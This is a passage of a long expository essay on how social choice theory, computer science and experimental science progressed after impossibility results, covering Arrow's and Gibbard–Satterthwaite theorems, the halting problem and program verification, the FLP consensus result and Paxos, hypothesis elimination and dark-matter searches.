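Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that this always works for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, in this case the second. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no arrangement on a line makes Condorcet's original rankings single-peaked. The reason is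 that each option is someone's last choice, but a single-peaked voter never puts the middle one of three last.

But the guarantee fails when preferences don't fit the pattern. In 1969 Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik found the exact conditions under which majority decisions are consistent, and Sen admits that many real situations violate them. If three people vote on how to divide a cake and each wants the biggest share, two of them can outvote the third to replace any division with one that gives them both more.

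Another way around the theorem is to demand less of the group ranking. Sen showed in 1969 that Arrow's other conditions become compatible if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be. One such method puts x above y only when everyone prefers x, and otherwise declares a tie. With Condorcet's rankings, all three options tie, which is consistent but doesn't help the group choose. Allan Gibbard proved that every method that meets these weaker requirements creates an oligarchy, which in this example includes everyone. Members of an oligarchy get their way when they all agree, and each can veto any strict group preference that goes against their own.

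A more useful way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. The theorem covers only methods that take rankings as input. This restriction is part of its framework rather than one of its numbered conditions, like the assumption in the Coleman–Mandula theorem that symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra. Unlike Coleman and Mandula, Arrow defended his restriction, arguing that it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

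Suppose Condorcet's voters score the options instead of only ranking them. The first gives A 10, B 9 and C 0. The second gives B 10, C 1 and A 0, and the third gives C 10, A 1 and B 0. The totals for A, B and C are 11, 19 and 11, so B wins. But if nobody can compare one person's feelings with another's, the third voter's scores could just as well be ten times as large, and then C wins. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not by itself remove the impossibility. Comparing how well off different people are does remove it, even if the comparisons show only who is better off and not by how much.

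John Harsanyi had used richer information in 1955. He assumed that individuals and society both judge risky options by their expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, though choosing the weights still requires comparing utilities between people.

One way around Arrow's theorem is to compare one person's gains with another's losses, but the economist Lionel Robbins had persuaded many colleagues in the 1930s that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen replies that rough comparisons are often enough. For example, we don't need an exact scale to conclude that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Sen also warns against relying on reported satisfaction, because people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want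 little.

Arrow also overlooked grades, a simpler kind of information. In 2007 Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option, for instance from "excellent" to "terrible", and that the option with the highest middle grade win. If the scores above are grades, the middle ones are 1, 9 and 1, and B wins again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that his theorem did not cover such voting. But voters must mean roughly the same thing by a grade. If some are much stricter than others, a closely related impossibility result applies.

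### Strategic voting

Dropping independence allows the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With four candidates, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, then B beats A by 11 points to 10. The first voter can make A win by falsely ranking B last, which cuts B's total to 9. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have answered that his method was for honest people.

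Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that choose a single winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking, then every such method that is not a dictatorship will sometimes let a voter get a result they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking.

Single-peaked preferences provide a way around this theorem too. If the group adopts the median favourite, the voter who wants the low budget can change the result only by claiming to want a budget above the median, which moves the result further from what that voter wants. In 1980 Hervé Moulin described a family of such methods that add "phantom" voters with fixed favourites. As before, the guarantee covers only preferences that fit on a line. If the group instead draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice,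 nobody gains by lying, but the winner may be an option that almost everyone hates.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick relaxed a different demand in 1989. They asked whether a voter could work out which false ballot would succeed. They found a voting method for which counting the votes is easy but finding such a ballot is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which several countries use.

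This protection is limited because NP-hardness is a worst-case property. With three candidates there are only six rankings without ties, and a voter who knows the other ballots can try all six. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied random elections with three candidates, under methods that treat the candidates alike and are far from dictatorships. They proved that if a random voter replaces a sincere ballot with a random one, the probability of gaining falls no faster than an inverse polynomial in the number of voters, so useful lies do not become exponentially rare as the electorate grows.

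### Theorems found by computer

By the 2000s the conditions were formal enough for computers to handle. Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin reduced Arrow's theorem by hand to the case of two voters and three options. They then verified that case with a SAT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be true.

In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) used the approach to look for new theorems about how someone who ranks single objects should rank sets of them. This matters for elections because a voter considering lying may have to compare sets of tied winners. Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg had proved in 1984 that two natural principles conflict when there are six or more objects. The first is that adding an object better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one worse than everything in it makes the set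 worse. The second is that adding the same new object to two sets never reverses their order.

Geist and Endriss first proved that, for principles of a certain logical form, an impossibility that holds for one number of objects also holds for every larger number. They could then translate the principles for a small number of objects into a long formula, with one true-or-false variable for each statement such as "this set ranks at least as high as that one". Six objects allow about 10⁹⁷ rankings of the sets, too many to check one by one, but the solver confirmed the Kannai–Peleg result in about five seconds.

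The search covered every combination of 20 principles from the literature, about a million in all, with up to eight objects. In roughly a day it produced 84 impossibility theorems, each minimal because dropping any one principle or having fewer objects removes the conflict. One theorem showed a conflict among principles that an article published in 2000 had called consistent.

Many of the 84 results follow easily from known ones, so their number alone is a poor measure of progress. The record of which combinations are consistent is more valuable. The search found 312,432 inconsistent combinations. For each of the others, more than 700,000 in all, some ranking satisfies the combination for up to eight objects.

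### Is democracy impossible?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that election results cannot express the will of the people, and that voting can only serve to remove officials. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, identifies three strands in Riker's argument: majorities may be cyclical, different voting methods may choose different winners from the same preferences, and people can manipulate the procedure. In Condorcet's example, whoever sets the agenda can make C win by holding the vote between A and B first.

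Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, replies that these problems are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter. Arrow's theorem does not justify dictatorship, although Mackie, as a graduate student, had met someone who thought Arrow and Riker had shown that China needed a Communist Party dictatorship. Dictatorship meets four of Arrow's conditions by violating the fifth, and the theorem does not show that the fifth is the least important.

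How often cycles occur is an empirical question. If three voters rank three options and all six rankings are equally likely, a cycle occurs in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 per cent. The figure approaches 100 per cent as the number of options grows, and Riker relied on calculations of this sort. But voters' preferences are not random, and Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that cycles may become rare once the models allow for groups of voters with similar views. Romania's 2009 presidential election does seem to have involved a cycle. Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană in the second round with 50.33 per cent, but polls suggest that Băsescu would have lost to Crin Antonescu, who would have lost to Geoană.

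The second strand of Riker's argument does not depend on a cycle. In an example of Mackie's, 40 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. A has the most first places and wins a plurality vote. B beats each rival head to head and also wins the Borda count. C would win a run-off between the top two, beating A by 60 to 40. These preferences are even single-peaked. Mackie treats the result as a defect of plurality voting and argues that the better methods usually agree. This is a reasonable defence of voting, but the choice of method can still decide an election. The review article *Can Populism be Defended?* likewise finds Mackie's case powerful against Riker's factual claims but less convincing on the theory.

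### Possible and impossible lie close together

By contrast, Sen's Nobel lecture calls the work of singling out one method "something of an exercise in brinkmanship". If several methods meet a set of conditions, a theorist must add conditions until only one method is left, and adding one more can eliminate that method too. A proof that exactly one method meets certain conditions is therefore always close to an impossibility. Arrow's theorem is an example, since *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that it also characterises dictatorship as the only method that meets all his conditions except non-dictatorship. On this view, a field that derives its methods from axioms should be expected to produce many impossibility theorems, and the useful question is whether the axioms are reasonable.

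The argument explains why impossibility theorems need not be a bad sign, but a field could produce them without ever finding a method worth using. Better evidence is that by the 1980s, unlike in 1950, economists could state exactly when majority voting is consistent and what information about people a given judgement of social welfare requires. They could also design methods that reward honesty when preferences are single-peaked.

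Social choice theorists could also build better measures of poverty. The usual measure had been the share of people below a poverty line, which a government can reduce by taking money from the poorest and giving it to those just under the line. In 1976 Sen derived from axioms the index H[I + (1 − I)G], where H is that share, I is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the line, and G measures inequality among them. Sen credits this work to the wider range of information that social choice theorists had come to accept. Researchers have since applied Arrow's framework to other aggregation problems, such as combining expert judgements or the human values an AI system should follow.

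By this standard the field matured, though not only because of Arrow's theorem, since Black's result came first. Economists had also compared people's welfare freely until the 1930s, so part of the later progress was a return to a practice they had abandoned, now with an exact account of why they needed it. Some questions remain open, including which voting method to use, and new proofs of the theorem still appear. For example, *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) separates what makes a method dictatorial from why Arrow's conditions force it to be so. Such work improves understanding of the theorem but doesn't yield better methods.

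The progress was also slow to appear. Nearly twenty years passed between Arrow's first paper and Sen's main results. When Baumol made his remark about obituaries in 1965, little in the published work showed that the state he described was temporary.

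## How did computer science make progress after its impossibility proofs?

Computer science had impossibility theorems before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem, and it is undecidable because no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

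The proof assumes that a checker H can take any program and any input and always correctly determine whether the program stops on that input. One can then use H to write a program D, which takes the text of a program P and runs H to check whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D either way, so no such checker exists.

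One checker may succeed on a program that another fails on. For any single program and input, some algorithm gives the correct answer, since either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" must be right.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that nearly every other question about what programs do is undecidable too. A program's behaviour here means the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

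The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Assume that programs that never give any output lack the property (if they have it, use the opposite property instead), and let Q be a program that has it. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, write a program R that runs P on x, discards the result, and then does whatever Q does. If P stops, R behaves like Q and has the property. If P runs forever, R never gives any output and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

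Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. For example, "every output is even" is a non-trivial property, so no algorithm decides it for all programs, but a program that reads a whole number n and outputs 2n plainly has it. This difference also matters when people apply the theorem to AI systems. Any given set of axioms does leave some facts about some programs unprovable, but programmers rarely need to write such programs.

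### Checking programs anyway

Program verification means proving or exhaustively checking that a program has a stated property. Researchers made it practical by giving up one of three things that the impossibility theorems assume a checker must provide.

One option is to restrict the programs. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core, for instance to filter network traffic. One that never stopped could hang the whole machine. Until 2019, Linux rejected any eBPF program that contained a loop. Without loops, a program can only move forward through its instructions, so it has to reach the end. But programmers had to write out repeated steps in full. Linux now accepts a loop if its checker can verify that the number of repetitions is limited.

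A checker can also handle a much wider range of programs but sometimes return "don't know". Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether drivers, the programs that connect Windows to devices such as printers, follow rules such as never requesting a lock they already hold. It reports a violation, reports that the rule holds, or stops without an answer when it runs out of time or memory.

A checker can also be designed to make errors in one direction only. Astrée, an analyser that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed in Paris, looks for faults such as division by zero. It may raise false alarms, but if it raises no alarm, the program has no faults of the kinds it covers. It works partly by tracking the range of values each variable can take. Suppose x lies between 0 and 5, and a program computes y = x − x + 1. A simple calculation with ranges puts x − x between −5 and 5, and y between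 −4 and 6. That range includes 0, so an analyser that used only this method would raise a false alarm if the program divided by y, although y is always 1.

The reasoning behind Rice's theorem also shows that any analyser that always finishes and never misses a fault must raise false alarms on some programs. But it may raise none on the programs people care about. In 2003 the analyser Astrée checked the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, with no false alarms.

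### A kernel with a proof

These three tools check limited properties automatically. To prove that a program does everything in its specification, people have traditionally written the proof themselves and had a computer check each step. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the team first completed the proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. Design, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including much new research and many new tools, and the team thought it could repeat the work in less than ten. By 2015, new features and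 further proofs had brought the total length of the proofs to around 500,000 lines.

The team also restricted the programs it had to verify. Slides from 2009 by NICTA, the Australian research centre where the team worked, list C features that the programmers gave up, including goto statements, unions and references to local variables. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes how they designed the kernel itself to make the proof tractable. These restrictions made it feasible for people to prove the kernel correct, though they did not make its correctness decidable by a general algorithm.

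Much of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. One example is that no two objects overlap in memory. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, and a small change to the kernel could break many of them. One new feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

The proof showed that the C code does what the specification describes, provided that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work as assumed. Klein and colleagues later extended the proof to the binary code, so it no longer depended on the compiler. But a specification can also be wrong, and NICTA counted about 150 errors in this one, besides those in the design and the code. Trustworthy Systems reports 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and early use had found only 16 before the main verification of that code began.

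A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried to verify an operating-system kernel in the late 1970s. After five person-years, it had finished about a fifth of its proofs, and simplifying the kernel to make the proofs easier had slowed it roughly tenfold. Rice's theorem applied equally to both projects, and the main difference between them was thirty years of work on programs that help people write and check proofs.

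### Agreement when one computer may crash

Turing proved his theorem decades before people began to verify large programs. In distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate over a network, researchers proved a comparable theorem while engineers were still working out how to build the systems it applied to.

Suppose computers at two banks handle a transfer between them. Both must record it or both must discard it, even if one of them crashes halfway. In the more general consensus problem, each computer in a group starts with a value, 0 or 1, and all those that keep working must settle on the same value. This is hard because when a computer falls silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. They may wait forever if they wait for it, but if they go ahead, it may turn out to have decided differently.

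Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no protocol fully overcomes this difficulty under the following assumptions:

1. Each computer is deterministic, so its state and the messages it receives fix what it does next.
2. There is no limit on how long messages take or how slowly computers run, and the computers have no synchronised clocks.
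3. Every message eventually arrives, uncorrupted and exactly once.
4. At most one computer crashes, and the others have no means of detecting that it has.

Their demands on the protocol were weak. Computers must never reach different decisions, 0 and 1 must both be possible outcomes, and at least one computer must eventually decide. They proved that any protocol that meets the first two demands can run forever without any computer reaching a decision.

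The proof follows the state of the whole system, including messages not yet delivered. A state is undecided if both outcomes are still possible from it, and committed if only one is, even if no computer has worked that out yet.

The first step is to show that the system can start undecided. We can line up the possible starting states so that each differs from the next in only one computer's value. If every state were committed, somewhere in the line a state committed to 0 would be next to one committed to 1. If the computer whose value differs crashes before doing anything, the others receive the same information in both cases, so they reach the same decision, which contradicts one of the two commitments.

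It remains to show that the system can stay undecided. Take any undecided state and any message m on its way to a computer p. Suppose delivering m always commits the system, however late m arrives. Both outcomes are still possible, so delivering m at some points commits the system to 0 and at others to 1. There must then be two states, one step apart, where delivering m in the first commits the system to 0, say, and delivering it in the second commits the system to 1.

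If a different computer takes that step, the two computers act independently, so delivering m before the step leads to the same state as delivering it after. That state would be committed to both 0 and 1, which is impossible.

So p must take the step. Suppose p stops just before taking it. The other processes must eventually decide without p, because it may have crashed. But p may only be slow. If it resumes and receives m straight away, the outcome must be 0, and if it takes the other step first, the outcome must be 1. Whatever the others decided, one of these possibilities contradicts it. So m can arrive at some point without committing the system to an outcome.

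Repeating this for each computer in turn, always with its oldest message, produces an endless run in which every message arrives but no computer decides. No computer crashes in this run, but the protocol never finishes because it has to allow for the possibility that one has crashed.

This is a worst-case result, since it depends on an unlucky order of events that continues forever. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that no algorithm can cope with every possible single failure, though one may cope with many. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice", and called for more realistic assumptions about timing and less stringent demands. They also gave a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of the computers are working at the start and none crashes later.

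### Which assumption each solution gave up

Michael Ben-Or dropped determinism in 1983. Aspnes describes Ben-Or's protocol in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*. With five computers, of which at most two may crash, each computer starts a round by sending its preferred value to all five, itself included. It then waits for three such messages. If all three agree, it sends everyone a message that ratifies that value, and otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for three of these second messages. If all three ratify a value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it adopts the value as its preference for the next round. If all three are blank, it flips a coin to choose a new preference.

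Two computers cannot ratify different values in the same round, because each value would need three of the five preferences. If one computer decides after receiving three ratifications, any other that hears from three of the five computers must receive at least one of those ratifications. Every computer still running then enters the next round with the same preference, and they all decide on it.

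Endless runs remain possible, but their total probability is zero. In the worst case, the expected time grows exponentially with the number of computers, because progress may depend on all their coins landing the same way. With ten computers, the chance of that is 1 in 512. Aspnes points out that no randomised protocol can finish in every run under these assumptions. If one did, replacing its coin flips with fixed values would give a deterministic protocol of the kind the theorem rules out.

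Another way around an impossibility proof is to assume more about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), considered two intermediate cases. In one, message delays have an unknown limit. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however late messages are, and finish once the limit has held for long enough.

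This requires more than half of the computers to keep working. Otherwise, two halves that temporarily lost contact might each treat the other as crashed and reach different decisions. If faulty computers can send false messages instead of just stopping, more than two-thirds must work correctly.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg instead dropped the assumption that computers cannot detect crashes. They added a failure detector, which lists the computers it suspects have crashed and may be wrong infinitely often. The computers can reach consensus if a majority of them keep working and the detector eventually meets two conditions: each crashed computer is permanently suspected by at least one working computer, and at least one working computer is not suspected by any of the others. If the detector never meets these conditions, the computers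 may fail to decide, but any that do decide will agree.

Engineers can build such a detector with timeouts. Each computer regularly announces that it is running, and the others suspect it has crashed if they hear nothing for a while. If they are wrong, they wait longer next time. Chandra and Toueg note that timeouts cannot be guaranteed to work when delays have no limit, because a detector that always met the conditions would contradict the 1985 theorem. With Vassos Hadzilacos, they proved that no weaker detector suffices when a majority of computers keep working. Their proof established how much information about crashes computers need to reach consensus, whereas the 1985 theorem had shown only that they need some further information.

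Leslie Lamport's Paxos algorithm prevents computers from deciding on different values under the original assumptions about timing, even if messages are lost, but does not guarantee that they will reach a decision. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explains the algorithm in two phases. First, a proposer picks a new number and asks a majority of the group to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. Those that reply also report the highest-numbered proposal they have already accepted, if any. The proposer must then propose the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported, or any value if none was reported. Once a majority accepts the proposal, the decision is final. Any two majorities have a member in common, so later proposers always receive a report of a value that a majority has accepted and must propose it again.

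But two proposers can block each other indefinitely. One obtains promises for proposal 1, the other obtains promises for proposal 2 before the first can finish, the first starts again with proposal 3, and so on. The usual remedy is to elect a leader and let only the leader make proposals. Lamport notes that, by the 1985 theorem, a reliable election needs randomness or real time, such as timeouts. If two computers both act as leader, the system may make no progress, but it will not produce conflicting decisions.

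### What a hundred proofs were good for

Lamport discovered the Paxos algorithm while trying to prove an impossibility. According to his notes on *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), the paper that introduced Paxos, colleagues claimed that their file system would stay consistent despite any number of crashes and keep working as long as a majority of its computers did. Lamport thought this was impossible and set out to prove it.

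In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989), Nancy Lynch recommends alternating between working on an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, because the reason one attempt fails often helps with the other. She estimates that her first guess about which would succeed was wrong half the time. In one case, she and her colleagues expected to prove that n programs sharing a resource fairly need a shared variable with at least n possible values. By studying why their proofs failed, they found an algorithm that needs only about n/2 values.

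Lynch counted more than a hundred impossibility proofs in distributed computing, including lower bounds, and found that they all use the same idea. A computer can act only on its own state and what it has received, so it must act the same way in any two situations where these are the same. The consensus proof uses this idea in the step where p is silenced. Lynch also says that such proofs are much easier in distributed computing than in most other areas. Her later retrospective, *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025), contrasts this with single-computer algorithms, for which lower bounds were still very hard to prove. The number of proofs is therefore weak evidence of progress, much like the 84 theorems that Geist and Endriss's computer search produced in a day.

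The precise definitions that the proofs required are better evidence. Early papers on sharing a resource each presented a new algorithm, but they stated the problem loosely and solved slightly different versions of it, so their results were hard to compare. In the 1970s Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard wanted to prove that two programs cannot share a resource fairly using a variable with only two values. To do so, they had to define exactly what counts as a solution and what programs may do. Such definitions are necessary for an impossibility proof to make sense, though not for an algorithm to be useful.

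Lynch's most direct case for impossibility results is that they show when to stop looking for an algorithm or trying to improve one. She adds that most system developers will keep trying anyway, often reasonably, because they can settle for something that works with high probability. But the proof means they have to state what their system actually guarantees. One team was surprised to learn that the guarantee it thought it offered was impossible, and it kept the project but corrected its claims. Another designer's reaction to the 1985 theorem was "of course", since experience had already taught her that such things could not be done. But Lynch doubts that the designer could have said exactly what was impossible, or under which assumptions.

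These anecdotes come from someone who helped prove the theorem, but later practitioners also valued such results. In *The Essential Nancy Lynch*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, chose five favourite papers by Lynch, three of which are impossibility proofs or surveys of such proofs. One is the proof of the CAP theorem she wrote with Seth Gilbert. Under this theorem, a service on a network that can lose messages cannot guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer reflects the latest completed update. Brooker considers the theorem important to practice but finds that people misinterpret it far more often than the 1985 result. About half of Gilbert and Lynch's paper covers ways around the theorem.

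Much of the rest of the theory was harder to apply. Harvard's *Failure detectors* describes the algorithms of Ben-Or and of Chandra and Toueg as impractical, because they send many messages and are better suited to proofs than to implementation, though practical protocols rely on many of the same features. Even Paxos took years to catch on. Lamport submitted the paper in 1990, and the referees found it mildly interesting but not very important. It appeared eight years later, after engineers at his laboratory had needed the algorithm and implemented it. Chandra, by then at Google, helped build a database on Paxos, and in 2007 he and two colleagues reported significant gaps between the published algorithm and what a real system needs. The algorithm fits on a page, but their implementation took several thousand lines of code. Applying an impossibility theorem takes a designer much less work,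 which consists of checking whether its assumptions hold and changing any guarantees the system makes that conflict with it.

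## How much is learned when an approach or hypothesis is ruled out?

Experimenters rarely have a theorem to apply. They rule out hypotheses one at a time, and a long tradition holds that science advances mainly in this way. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed a test of whether bodies are heavy by their own nature or because the earth attracts them, which was to take two clocks up a tall steeple, one driven by hanging weights and the other by a spring. If the earth's attraction causes weight and fades with distance, the weight-driven clock should run slow. John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes, from 1843, also work by elimination. If an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two differ in a single circumstance, one can rule out everything they share as the cause.

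In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt argued that some fields move much faster than others because they eliminate hypotheses systematically. Researchers list alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and carry it out cleanly. They then repeat the process with finer versions of the remaining hypotheses. Platt wrote that "any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure and must be rechecked." He also recommended listing several hypotheses because people with only one tend to become attached to it and bend the facts to fit it.

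Platt's examples came from molecular biology and particle physics. After Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, Meselson and Stahl tested whether the strands stay together when a cell divides, and found that they separate. In physics, Lee and Yang asked whether certain reactions conserve mirror symmetry. One of the experiments showing that they do not went from an idea over supper to a signal at four the next morning.

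This is a selection of successes, and *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* records severe criticism of Platt's history and of his idealised picture of the two fields. Molecular biologists may also have worked quickly because they could often reduce a question to two or three possible answers, and they may have liked Platt's method for the same reason.

*Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* compares strong inference to Sherlock Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. The maxim holds only if the truth was among the hypotheses considered. A yes-or-no question guarantees this, since a reaction either conserves mirror symmetry or doesn't. But many different theories are compatible with a reaction that doesn't, so ruling out conservation leaves open which of them is correct.

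An elimination can also be mistaken, as one of Platt's own examples was. A version of Gell-Mann and Ne'eman's theory of particle families predicted quarks, particles with a third of the usual electric charge. Experimenters had not found any, so Platt concluded that "this branch must be rejected". But from 1968, experiments that fired electrons at protons found small charged objects inside the protons. Physicists later worked out that the strong force keeps quarks from ever escaping alone, so the earlier searches had ruled out only free quarks.

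### Options that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists' lists of candidate theories have usually been incomplete. Scientists repeatedly accepted a theory after rejecting its known rivals, even though the evidence supported equally well another theory that nobody had thought of yet. Later scientists then adopted that other theory. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

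Stanford's main cases come from the study of inheritance. In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent's body had no part in making. Francis Galton proposed this within a decade. August Weismann later assumed that cells specialise by receiving different shares of the hereditary material, and seems not to have considered that every cell might keep a full set.

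One reply is that modern science has far more people and better instruments, so it explores more options than a few Victorian naturalists could. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may push scientists towards safe variations on accepted ideas. Other philosophers reply that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive in new ones, so a theory can be largely right even if a better one replaces it. This argument helps justify trust in current theories, but it helps less with deciding what to work on, because it is hard to tell in advance which parts will survive.

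Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued in 2015 that if many able people search for an alternative and fail, that is some evidence that few alternatives exist. The evidence is weak, though, because the search would also fail if alternatives were plentiful but hard to find.

The physicist Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, assumes that unknown alternatives exist, but thinks they give a reason for caution only once someone has at least partly developed them. He therefore urges scientists to build as many rivals to the leading theory as they can, even when it is doing well. A rival may suggest a test that nobody would otherwise have imagined. Following Mill, Oriti also wants to keep rejected theories available because they may still be true or contain part of the truth. Quarks are a good example. His advice is compatible with Platt's as long as researchers record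 why they rejected each option, so that they can reconsider it if the reason fails.

### When elimination increases uncertainty

A small calculation shows how much depends on the options missing from the list. Suppose a field has four named hypotheses and a catch-all, "none of the options thought of so far", and gives each of the five a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that the catch-all covers 16 equally likely options, each with a probability of 0.2/16, or 0.0125.

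The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the hypotheses, where p is a hypothesis's probability. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At the start, the four named hypotheses contribute 4 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 1.86 bits, and the 16 unknown ones contribute 16 × 0.0125 × log₂ 80 = 1.26 bits, for a total of 3.12 bits.

Experiments then eliminate the named hypotheses one by one, without favouring any of the survivors. If k items remain, counting the catch-all as one, each has probability 1/k, and finding the right one takes log₂ k bits. If it is the catch-all, choosing among its 16 options takes another 4 bits. The expected total is therefore log₂ k + 4/k bits.

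| Named hypotheses left | Probability of the catch-all | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 2.322 + 0.800 = 3.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.000 + 1.000 = 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.585 + 1.333 = 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 + 2.000 = 3.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.000 + 4.000 = 4.00 |

The first two eliminations reduce the uncertainty slightly and the next two increase it. After four successful experiments, researchers are less certain of the answer than when they began, because the probability has moved from a few definite ideas to a large set of unexplored options. Elimination narrows the search only when the catch-all contains few options. With only two, uncertainty would fall at every step, from 2.52 bits to 1, and with 87 or more it would rise at every step.

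The experiments were still worth running. Before the last one, the uncertainty was 3 bits, and the remaining named hypothesis had an even chance of being right. The test would leave either 0 bits or 4, so the expected uncertainty afterwards was 2 bits, an expected gain of one bit of information. That was the largest expected gain of any of the experiments, compared with only 0.72 bits for the first, but the field was unlucky in the result. It also ended up less wrong, because it had started with 80 per cent confidence in four false hypotheses.

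Researchers cannot do this calculation in real fields, because nobody knows how many options the catch-all contains or what probability to give it. A rough sign of both is how easily people produce new hypotheses when the old ones fail.

### The search for dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. Astronomers infer it from its gravity, but nobody knows what it consists of. A leading candidate is the weakly interacting massive particle (WIMP), a hypothetical particle that would occasionally collide with an atomic nucleus. The most sensitive detector for most WIMP masses is LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a tank holding ten tons of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. A nucleus that recoils from a collision gives off a flash of light and some electrons. An electric field pulls the electrons to the top of the tank, where they cause a second flash.

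Physicists express the results as limits on the cross-section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to the particle. In 2012 the XENON100 experiment excluded cross-sections above 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres for the masses to which it was most sensitive. The LZ result published in 2025, from 280 days of data, set a limit a thousand times lower, at about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres, for a particle of about 40 GeV, or roughly 40 times the mass of a proton. Both limits are for the simplest kind of interaction, which doesn't depend on the spin of the nucleus.

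The limits are weaker at other masses. Light particles barely move a xenon nucleus, and heavy ones must be rarer because astronomers know roughly the total mass of dark matter. In December 2025 LZ reported that a search for particles between 3 and 9 GeV also found none. For interactions that depend on spin, the IceCube neutrino detector in Antarctica looks for dark matter collecting in the Sun. *The Dark Matters at ICRC 2025* (2025) gives IceCube's limits at 100 GeV as 10⁻⁴¹ to 10⁻⁴² square centimetres, about 40 times stricter than before.

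Physicists disagree about how much these exclusions show. Critics such as Sabine Hossenfelder object that theorists can always adjust a model so that its particle is just beyond what experiments can detect. Defenders point out that the original case for WIMPs predicted how readily they annihilate, not a particular scattering rate. WIMPs in the early universe would have destroyed one another until the expansion separated them, and the amount of dark matter left over indicates how readily they did so. In 2018 Rebecca Leane and colleagues tested that prediction directly and found that WIMPs that annihilate in the simplest way into visible particles could still have any mass from about 20 GeV to roughly 100,000 GeV.

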